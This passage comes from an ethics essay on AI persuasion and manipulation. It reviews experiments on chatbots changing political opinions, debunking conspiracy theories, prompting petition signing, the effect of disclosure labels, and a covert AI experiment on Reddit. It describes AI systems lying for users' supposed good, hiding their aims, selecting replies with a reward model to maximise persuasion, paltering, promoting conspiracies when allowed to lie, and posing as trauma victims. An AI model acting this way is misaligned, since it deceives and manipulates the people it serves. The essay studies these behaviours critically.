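The most serious difficulty is that somebody has to estimate q, and the company that wants to use the trick is not an impartial judge. The natural check is to ask the user. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". But the influence may change the standards by which users judge. A nurse who becomes a manager may come to care more about status than about patients, and then sincerely report that the assistant was right. The Cosmos Institute essay describes how this could build up over time, as each recommendation shapes the preferences that the system uses for the next one, until the user wants whatever the system recommends. High satisfaction scores would then provide very little evidence about q.

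It is also unclear who should judge if the user can't. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which concerns AI designed to help people flourish, lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates for deciding what flourishing is, but doesn't choose among them. Until someone can check q, a consequentialist has good reason not to act on a developer's claim that it is high. This reply applies even to well-meaning and well-informed developers, but it is a practical one, and outsiders can check the answers to some questions. For example, doctors have known for decades that quitting smoking is good for people.

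### Trust, practice and rules

The side effect in the nurse's example comes from one lie to one person. If career assistants routinely lied to people for their own good, the damage would be much larger, because nobody could trust anything an assistant said, even when it was true. This suggests judging the practice and not just the single lie, as rule consequentialists do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), they select rules solely by how good the rules' consequences are, then use those rules to determine which acts are wrong. On this theory, the lie to the smoker was wrong if a rule against such lies does more good than the alternatives, even though this particular lie did no harm.

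*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* gives two reasons for not letting people decide what to do by calculating the consequences of each act. First, they calculate badly, and often in their own favour. For example, most people believe that the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. Second, people need firm assurances that others will keep promises and not steal from them, and there might not be enough trust in a society where everyone decided case by case. AI may weaken the first reason by calculating better than we do, although a company would still have a motive to skew the calculations. The second reason applies even to an AI that calculates accurately, because if it lied only when lying was for the best, its users still couldn't tell which of its statements were lies.

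One objection is that a rule with exceptions would do better still. Perhaps an assistant should be free to lie when q is very high, the stakes are serious and honest persuasion has failed. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to stick to a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. For rules that humans follow, the usual reply is that complicated exceptions are hard to teach and easy to abuse. Software might follow them more reliably. But users would still be talking to an assistant that might be lying to them, and they couldn't check whether the conditions for lying held.

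Consent avoids this problem. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife that he is trying hard to quit and that she may use any technique, including manipulation, to help him. An assistant could offer the same arrangement as a setting and exaggerate only for people who turn it on, so everyone else could still trust what it says. A rule consequentialist therefore has a good case for a general ban on deceptive manipulation with an exception for people who opt in. The smoker's assistant would have broken that rule, because she had asked for help but not for invented stories.

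Mill also argued that our mental and moral powers, like our muscles, improve only with use. The Cosmos Institute essay applies this to someone who accepts a system's recommendation for every major decision over ten years. Each decision may turn out well, while she gradually loses the ability to make one herself. As early evidence, the essay cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments but 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it.

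Schoolwork is quite different from choosing a career, and ChatGPT wasn't manipulating the students. The argument also counts against any advice that people accept without thinking, even honest advice, so it does little to single out manipulation. Jonathan Baron's *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (2016) links manipulation to poor reflection more directly. On its utilitarian account, manipulation is bad because it aims to prevent good reflection, which is open-minded and serves the person's own goals, or to prevent the choice that such reflection would produce. The smoker's case is mixed on this account, because the lie made it harder for her to think clearly about her daughter but led to the choice she would have made if she had thought clearly.

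### What counts as a benefit

We need a theory of welfare to fill in B and H. The choice of theory hardly matters in the nurse's case, because most theories would count misery at work as bad for her, but it matters a great deal in the widower's, as Nozick's experience machine helps to show. Nozick thought that we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. He also thought that we want to be a certain sort of person, which somebody floating in a tank is not, and that we want contact with a reality that human beings didn't make. If he was right, a pleasant experience can be worth less to us because what it seems to be about isn't real.

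The companion's remark cheers the widower up, so B is positive for a hedonist. The only harm a hedonist could count is later unhappiness, such as the pain of realising that nobody had missed him. If he never realises this, H is close to zero. With H at zero and the other numbers the same as for the nurse, the threshold drops from 0.70 to 0.10.

An objective list theorist would also count losses he never feels. If he half believes the program missed him, he understands his own situation less well. If he now stays in on evenings when he used to see people, he is losing real friendship too. He could be worse off overall even though he feels better.

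These two theorists might agree on every fact about him and still disagree about whether the companion is good for him, so learning more about him would not settle their disagreement. An AI can raise its q by finding out what its user wants, enjoys and regrets, but it can't learn from his messages whether hedonism is true.

But the machine is a more extreme case than the companion, because the widower knows he is talking to a program and can switch it off. If he would otherwise have spent the evening watching television, an objective list theorist could regard the companion as a harmless pleasure. A hedonist would object to it if it cheered him up for a month and then left him lonelier, and experiments can test whether companions have this effect.

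In the 2020 article, Sunstein finds fault with all three families of theory. Hedonist theories leave out things people reasonably care about, preference theories don't account for people's mistakes or much of what a good life contains, and objective theories don't allow enough for how much people differ. He suggests that regulators start from a presumption that people on any side could accept. They should respect people's informed and reasonably unbiased choices about their own lives, unless there is good reason to think those choices are making their lives go badly. This favours leaving the widower his companion as long as he understands what it is, though a remark like "I missed you" could confuse him about that.

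### Autonomy as a part of welfare

Mill gave a chapter of *On Liberty* the title "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". If running your own life is itself part of what makes your life go well, manipulation costs you something even when everything else turns out for the best. Call that cost A. The condition for manipulating someone becomes

q > (H + T + A) / (B + H)

If A is 3 in the nurse's case, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80. If A is 9 or more, no degree of accuracy is enough. A consequentialist who thinks this way can say that beneficial manipulation is bad in one respect, and that an honest method is better whenever both would work equally well. This sounds very much like the view that beneficial manipulation is a pro tanto wrong.

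It doesn't remove the dispute with Kantians, though, because A is a quantity that a large enough benefit always outweighs. With A still at 9, raising the benefit from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold to 0.25. Kantians who think manipulation is absolutely wrong must reject this trade-off. Those who think it is pro tanto wrong can agree that some goods are important enough to justify it, but they would deny that being lied to is just one more item to subtract from the smoker's gains.

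The difference between the two views is clearest when manipulation would protect autonomy. Suppose one lie tonight would free the smoker from a hundred manipulative cigarette advertisements over the coming years. A consequentialist who counts autonomy should approve of the lie for the sake of autonomy alone, since it causes one loss and prevents a hundred. A Kantian would say that the developers owe her honesty now, whatever tobacco companies will do later. Giving autonomy more weight doesn't bring the consequentialist closer to this position, because the hundred losses then count for more as well as the one.

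If consequentialists count autonomy as part of welfare, their disagreement with dignity-based views is mostly verbal in ordinary cases, because both sides would tell the assistant to stick to the truth. But a regulator who relied on the consequentialist view would have to reconsider the rule against manipulation whenever a developer could show that manipulating people had a large enough benefit or left them more autonomous in the end.

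## How does conversational AI change people's minds?

The assistant that lied to the smoker appealed to her guilt, and most philosophical examples of manipulation rely on something similar. In experiments on political opinion, however, chatbots change minds mostly by making many factual claims, some of them false. It is harder to say whether this is manipulation, because a factual claim looks like a reason.

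### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten turns, and then rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies. They measured its effect by comparing people's final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

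Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive, but by less than many people expect. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.6 points, or 1.8 points among models to which they had given identical further training. They found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, whose makers train them further in different and undisclosed ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

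The researchers also trained models to persuade, using two methods. The first, having a model imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, made no significant difference. The second used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how far each possible reply will shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the average 7.3-point effect of Meta's openly available Llama models, and made a small Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The invented companion app worked in much the same way, except that it chose replies to bring users back rather than to change their opinions.

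The choice of strategy mattered too. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models instructed to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them. Human campaigners may still do better with these techniques than models do.

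### More claims, less accuracy

To find out why facts worked, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

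The researchers randomised the instructions and the training, but not the number of claims, so some of this link may come from other things that vary with the number of claims, such as how thorough or confident the model sounds. But the same pattern appeared whether they changed the model, its instructions or its training, which makes the link hard to dismiss.

About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

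| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power, with identical further training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Imitating past successful conversations (Llama) | No significant change | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Moving from the August 2024 GPT-4o to the March 2025 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

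The first row shows that persuasion and accuracy can rise together, while the last three show a trade-off. Most strikingly, instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts made it less accurate. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of well-supported ones.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. That is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, false claims also added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarized this by describing AIs as equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. Training a model to persuade therefore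 does not particularly reward either lying or accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal data. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who started out opposed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

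### Voters

In the same month, *Nature* published experiments by Lin and co-authors on real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the main one, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The initial effect was much smaller than those found on policy issues but larger than the average effect of a political advertisement. The chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing support.

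Effects were larger outside the Harris–Trump race. Scientific American reports samples of about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and says the biggest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelics. Vargiu and Nai put that shift in double digits. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* experiments, explained the difference to 404 Media in *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. He said American voters already knew a great deal about Harris and Trump, and the more evidence people have heard, the less any new evidence moves them. His explanation and the finding that the chatbots persuaded less when they did not use evidence both fit the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by giving people information.

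These chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts, and they mostly did. But in every country studied, those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although nobody had asked for this difference. So a developer who forbids lying can still end up running a campaign that misleads one side's audience more than the other's.

### Arguments made to measure

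Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models personal information, including people's age, party and explanations of their own views. This made the models only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.4 points on average and no more than one point with any method. These results bear on the common fear that AI will find and target each person's weak spots. Such tailoring would look much more like manipulation than a list of facts does.

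Two earlier studies also found little benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between tailored and generic GPT-4 messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, the much larger *Science* experiments found a clear advantage for interaction.

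*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the main contrary result. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With that information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human, and having the information did not help human debaters.

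The two results may be compatible. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, and fitting the argument to the listener may matter more when there is room for only one. Their estimate is also imprecise. The odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher when the opponent was a personalised GPT-4 rather than a human, but the plausible range is 26 to 161 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence mixed, with some studies finding gains of about three points and others little or none.

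Personalisation seems to be a minor factor in long political conversations. This is weaker evidence about the widower's companion, because a party affiliation and a paragraph of opinion provide much less information than a lonely man shares over many months, and his conversations with the companion aren't meant to change his mind about a policy.

### From opinions to actions

People who change their answer on a survey may not act on their new view. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could get people to act. The models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The study included 14,779 British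 adults. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates.

Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants also became more likely to donate to the organisation behind the petition. They were paid to take the survey, which kept them talking, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not apply to harder choices such as changing one's diet.

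Surprisingly, changing opinions and getting people to act were largely separate. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a modest link, but other results also suggest the two are separate. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, building up from small commitments to larger ones by 20.6, and mixing all the strategies by 23.7.

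Some of these strategies are much closer to manipulation than others. Helping people plan looks harmless, especially since the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Like the smoker, they wanted to do something but had not done it. Leading people through ever larger commitments, or getting them to imagine how much they will regret not signing, is closer to pressure. But planning worked at least as well as escalating commitments, and the best strategy beat the worst by only 7.5 points. A campaign that gave up the more questionable methods would lose some signatures, but apparently not many.

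A Google DeepMind study of manipulative cues by Akbulut and colleagues also measured people's actions, and the results varied by topic. Talking with Gemini made people more willing to sign a petition on public policy and to stake bonus money on an investment than reading one-sided cards did. In the health tasks, it made no detectable difference to what people did. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason for caution about a literature that draws mostly on British and American participants.

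Their data also suggest that the smoker's assistant used a poor method. In the conversations about public policy, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and actions, while maligning a group and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are correlations, and a model may use guilt when it is already failing to persuade. Still, they don't support the idea that emotional pressure is what makes AI persuasive.

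### Convinced or overwhelmed?

The chatbots made 22.5 claims in an average nine-minute conversation, or one every 24 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, describes the chatbots as overwhelming people with information. A trial against skilled human persuaders shows how much the speed matters.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study partly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. They chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses, but the AI still reliably beat them. It also won after they had practised against it and seen what it would have said at key moments. The coached experts tied with the AI only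 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

This fits two explanations. Someone who hears twenty good reasons should change their mind more than someone who hears five, so the AI may be more persuasive because it is better informed. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. The finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones slightly favours the second explanation, because it shows that listeners were not sorting good reasons from bad. The effect lasted a month, but that doesn't settle the question, because many people may never have tried to look things up. A better test would give listeners time and a search engine before asking for their final opinion. If reasons had convinced them, only the true claims should still persuade them.

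It can be reasonable to rely on claims we can't check, as patients do when they see a doctor. But a good doctor would give different advice if the evidence pointed the other way, while the chatbots in these experiments would have kept arguing for their assigned side even then. A listener who trusts such a chatbot the way a patient trusts a doctor is mistaken about what kind of speaker it is.

The reward model is a clear case of what Klenk calls careless influence, so on his account the people who deploy it could be manipulating users even in a conversation where every claim is true. Noggle's 1996 account is more lenient, because someone who tells a model to use facts may sincerely expect facts. This leniency seems too generous once the persuader knows that the same instruction led a recent model to get more than a third of its claims wrong.

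A chatbot can fall short of rational persuasion by being dishonest or by making claims faster than anyone can assess them. The second problem could be remedied by having the chatbot make fewer claims, provide sources, and give people time to read them. This would not require agreement on what manipulation is.

### Labels and warnings

If listeners mistake an advocate for an adviser, telling them the truth should weaken the advocate's influence. The most common proposal is to tell them they are dealing with an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some participants read that the author was an expert AI, some read that it was a human expert, and the rest read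 nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label of this kind with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and the third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions. Those instructions named the position the chatbot would argue for and its method, and told it to conceal its aim.

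Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 with the label alone. The label probably failed because people didn't need it to recognise the AI. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew that they had been talking to one. Disclosing the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured penalising it more heavily.

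This experiment comes close to measuring how far a method of influence passes the Kantian consent test. About half of the effect remained despite disclosure, so the chatbot's influence falls somewhere between the lie to the smoker and an honest argument. Lin and co-authors' experiments also suggest that AI can influence people who know its purpose. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still influenced them.

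The lost half may not all have been manipulation, though. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal that aim, and learning about the instruction might make anyone suspicious. Some participants may have rejected good arguments along with bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to test whether disclosure makes people better at telling true claims from false ones or just harder to persuade of anything.

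The same doubt applies to a more ambitious intervention. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging users towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. For about half of the participants, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve. The beliefs of participants who had these warnings moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants who used an ordinary chat window.

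That is a large reduction, but the interface took its tags from the chatbot's own plan, in which the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply. Real users would not have access to that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately, while an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them. If researchers with a list of 17 tactics can't reliably agree on which replies are manipulative, an app that warns the public will often be wrong. It would sometimes label an honest adviser as manipulative, and the experiment doesn't show what happens then because it did not include an honest adviser.

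### Outside the laboratory

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI can change beliefs in experiments at least as well as non-experts can. But it finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in ordinary life or works better there than what humans write. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns using their systems found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and voters outside a paid survey can close the window or listen to the other side. The report came out before the 2026 trials with petitions and expert debaters. Those trials strengthen the case that AI can persuade people who talk to it, but both used recruited participants, so they do little to resolve the doubts about ordinary life.

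The report notes that labels have not protected people and that those who know a lot about AI are deceived as easily as anyone else. It also treats deciding which influence is acceptable as a practical obstacle. To train a model to tell the truth, developers have to decide what counts as true, and clumsy training can teach the model subtler ways to deceive. To train it to serve users' wellbeing, they have to choose between what users want now and what they would want on reflection. Anyone monitoring a model's output for manipulation also has to define manipulation.

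Drawing the boundary too strictly or too loosely can both do harm. According to the report, measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. The evidence-heavy conversations that win votes are much like those that talk people out of conspiracy theories. A filter that blocked every appeal to guilt would have stopped the lie to the smoker, but might also have stopped the assistant from reminding her that her daughter had asked her to quit.

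## Is AI persuasion acceptable when it corrects false beliefs or improves behaviour?

The chatbots in the political experiments argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. Persuasion seems easier to defend when the persuader is right, or is at least trying to help. But people with good intentions can argue openly, deceive, or leave their aim undisclosed, and researchers have tried all three with AI.

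### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model over about eight minutes. The model argued against some participants' theories and responded to the specific evidence they had given. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

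The experiments included 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories. The conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversations in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Participants in the first experiment still held their new views two months later. The results were surprising because psychologists had mostly attributed conspiracy beliefs to needs that evidence doesn't satisfy, such as the need to feel in control. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

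*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations worked by repeating them with 1,290 people and changing one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| They told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
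| They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies | 13.8 |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without facts, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's own theory had about 79 per cent of the effect of a whole conversation. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still large among people who trusted it little. Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human doesn't seem to matter much either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants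 thought they were talking to a human.

The evidence on how long such changes last is less consistent. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tested 375 people who believed myths about psychology, such as that we use only 10 per cent of our brains. A conversation with an AI worked better than a textbook passage at first and after ten days. After two months, the conversation and the passage worked equally well, and both still worked better than an unrelated conversation.

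Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran similar conversations in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about seven points more than in the control groups. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, people who had been through the debunking conversation were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt. The conversations about Kirk's killing had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church a few weeks later.

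Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so the model relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories and more often advised people to wait until more was known. An honest adviser should do the same, even though it probably persuades fewer people.

### Why Kantians can accept open argument

Someone who hears an honest case against a conspiracy theory can check it, dispute it or ignore it. This persuasion doesn't depend on hiding anything, so it passes O'Neill's and Korsgaard's consent test, unlike the lie to the smoker.

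The 2024 experiments fell slightly short of this standard. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers described it as neutral while instructing it to persuade. A Kantian should object to that description. The later experiment suggests that it was also unnecessary, since announcing the AI's aim made little difference. The estimate is rough enough that Costello and colleagues could have missed a loss of about six points, but they put the probability that at least half the effect survived at 97 per cent or more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure roughly halved a political chatbot's effect, but it also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim.

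Developers can also drop the aim of persuading, since the AI did just as well when told only to inform. This makes it easier to pass Klenk's carelessness test, because a developer who asks for relevant facts, and would want different ones if the evidence changed, cares whether users see the reasons they have.

The requirement that the facts be true is harder to meet, because listeners can't tell whether a chatbot is meeting it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. When allowed to lie, an ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. Participants thought the arguments for the conspiracies were better and more informative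 than those against. A dishonest conversation can therefore feel much like an honest one, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that a chatbot respects them.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise in conspiracy belief to about 4.6 points, while its arguments against conspiracies worked nearly as well as before. The rise was smaller partly because the model sometimes started with the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. A later model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the conspiracies even when it was allowed to lie, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted them as instructed.

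The remaining 4.6 points seem to come largely from paltering, or misleading people with true statements. For example, a model can mention a suspicious-looking fact and leave out the ordinary explanation. Natural law theorists disagree about whether this is as bad as lying. Kantians have a clearer reason to object, because paltering works only if listeners don't know what the speaker has left out. Open argument is therefore respectful only if the overall picture is honest as well as each claim.

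A debunking chatbot must also be able to agree with users when they are right. About 1 per cent of participants in the 2024 study named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The model had instructions to argue against these too. Belief in them did not fall on average, but there were too few cases to support a firm conclusion.

None of these experiments measured whether people's lives went better afterwards. Natural law theorists can see a benefit without that evidence, because they count knowledge as a basic good. A hedonist would want to know whether former believers are happier, since some of them may miss the company of people who shared their theory. Consequentialists can also count benefits to others, because conspiracy theories can damage public health and encourage extremism.

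Some good causes benefit only other people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The donors may have gained nothing by giving. If the AI told them the truth about where their money would go, Kantians would not object, because they think giving someone honest reasons doesn't have to be justified by that person's welfare. A rule that allowed persuasion only when it benefited the listener would forbid much honest fundraising.

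### Invented identities on Reddit

Almost four million people belong to r/changemyview, a forum on the website Reddit. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted comments written by AI there. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes three versions of the system:

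- The generic version saw only the member's post.
- The personalised version also had the member's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their past posts and comments.
- The third version had further training on comments that had won deltas.

The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model selected one through a knockout tournament. The team commented on 1,061 posts and kept the 478 that were not later deleted. Personalised comments received a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent, and those from the third version 9 per cent. Human comments received one about 3 per cent of the time, but the comparison is loose because the team did not randomly assign posts to people.

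Some of the AI accounts pretended to be particular kinds of people to make their case. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators did not know about the experiment beforehand and said they would have refused permission.

The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

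The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They said members had asked for arguments against their views, a researcher had checked every comment for harm, and the subject was important enough to justify the breach. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the wider project was about whether AI could reduce polarisation. The university also opposed suppressing the results, saying the insights were important and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal.

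The team's other defence was that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. A Kantian would see this as close to an admission of wrongdoing, because it means that the method depended on denying people the chance to refuse. Members had agreed to let strangers argue with them, but not to be research subjects or to hear invented life stories. A reader who is told that a commenter was abused at 15 will reasonably treat his views on abuse as coming from experience. Because the experience was invented, the comment gave the reader a false reason, much as the assistant did to the smoker. The researchers are also more clearly open to the charge of using people than the assistant's developers are, because the developers wanted the smoker to be healthier, while the researchers wanted data.

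Researchers also deceive people in laboratory studies. Costello and colleagues had chatbots give participants false information about conspiracies, but those participants had signed up for a study. The researchers told them about the deception immediately afterwards and corrected the false claims. Participants then believed the conspiracies less than they had at the start.

Natural law theorists would condemn the invented identities as lies, however valuable the research. For consequentialists, that value matters a great deal. Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from paid volunteers who know that researchers are watching them, so a test among ordinary users could teach something useful about a real danger. Consequentialists would also have to weigh the damage to the forum. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were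 arguing with people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI comments, argues that research ethics concentrates on individual consent, but that such experiments may also harm communities.

The researchers could have studied the danger in less damaging ways. OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. The profiling achieved little, since personalised comments did only about one percentage point better than generic ones, well within the margin of error. Nobody can tell whether the invented identities helped, because the experiment included no version of the system designed to work without them. Even without appealing to dignity, a consequentialist therefore has good grounds to think the experiment was wrong.

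The moderators said that even a properly designed study conducted this way would be unethical, though a consequentialist might accept one. Their position amounts to a dignity-based limit, and the university's reply that the risks were minimal doesn't address it.

The team might have avoided this problem by asking the forum in advance whether it would accept some deceptive posts for research, without saying when they would appear. In a comment below Retraction Watch's report, a reader borrowed the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that if people have agreed that a certain type of secret is acceptable, nobody needs to ask them about each one. The reader suspected that most members would have said no, which would have been a reason to drop the plan rather than to avoid asking.

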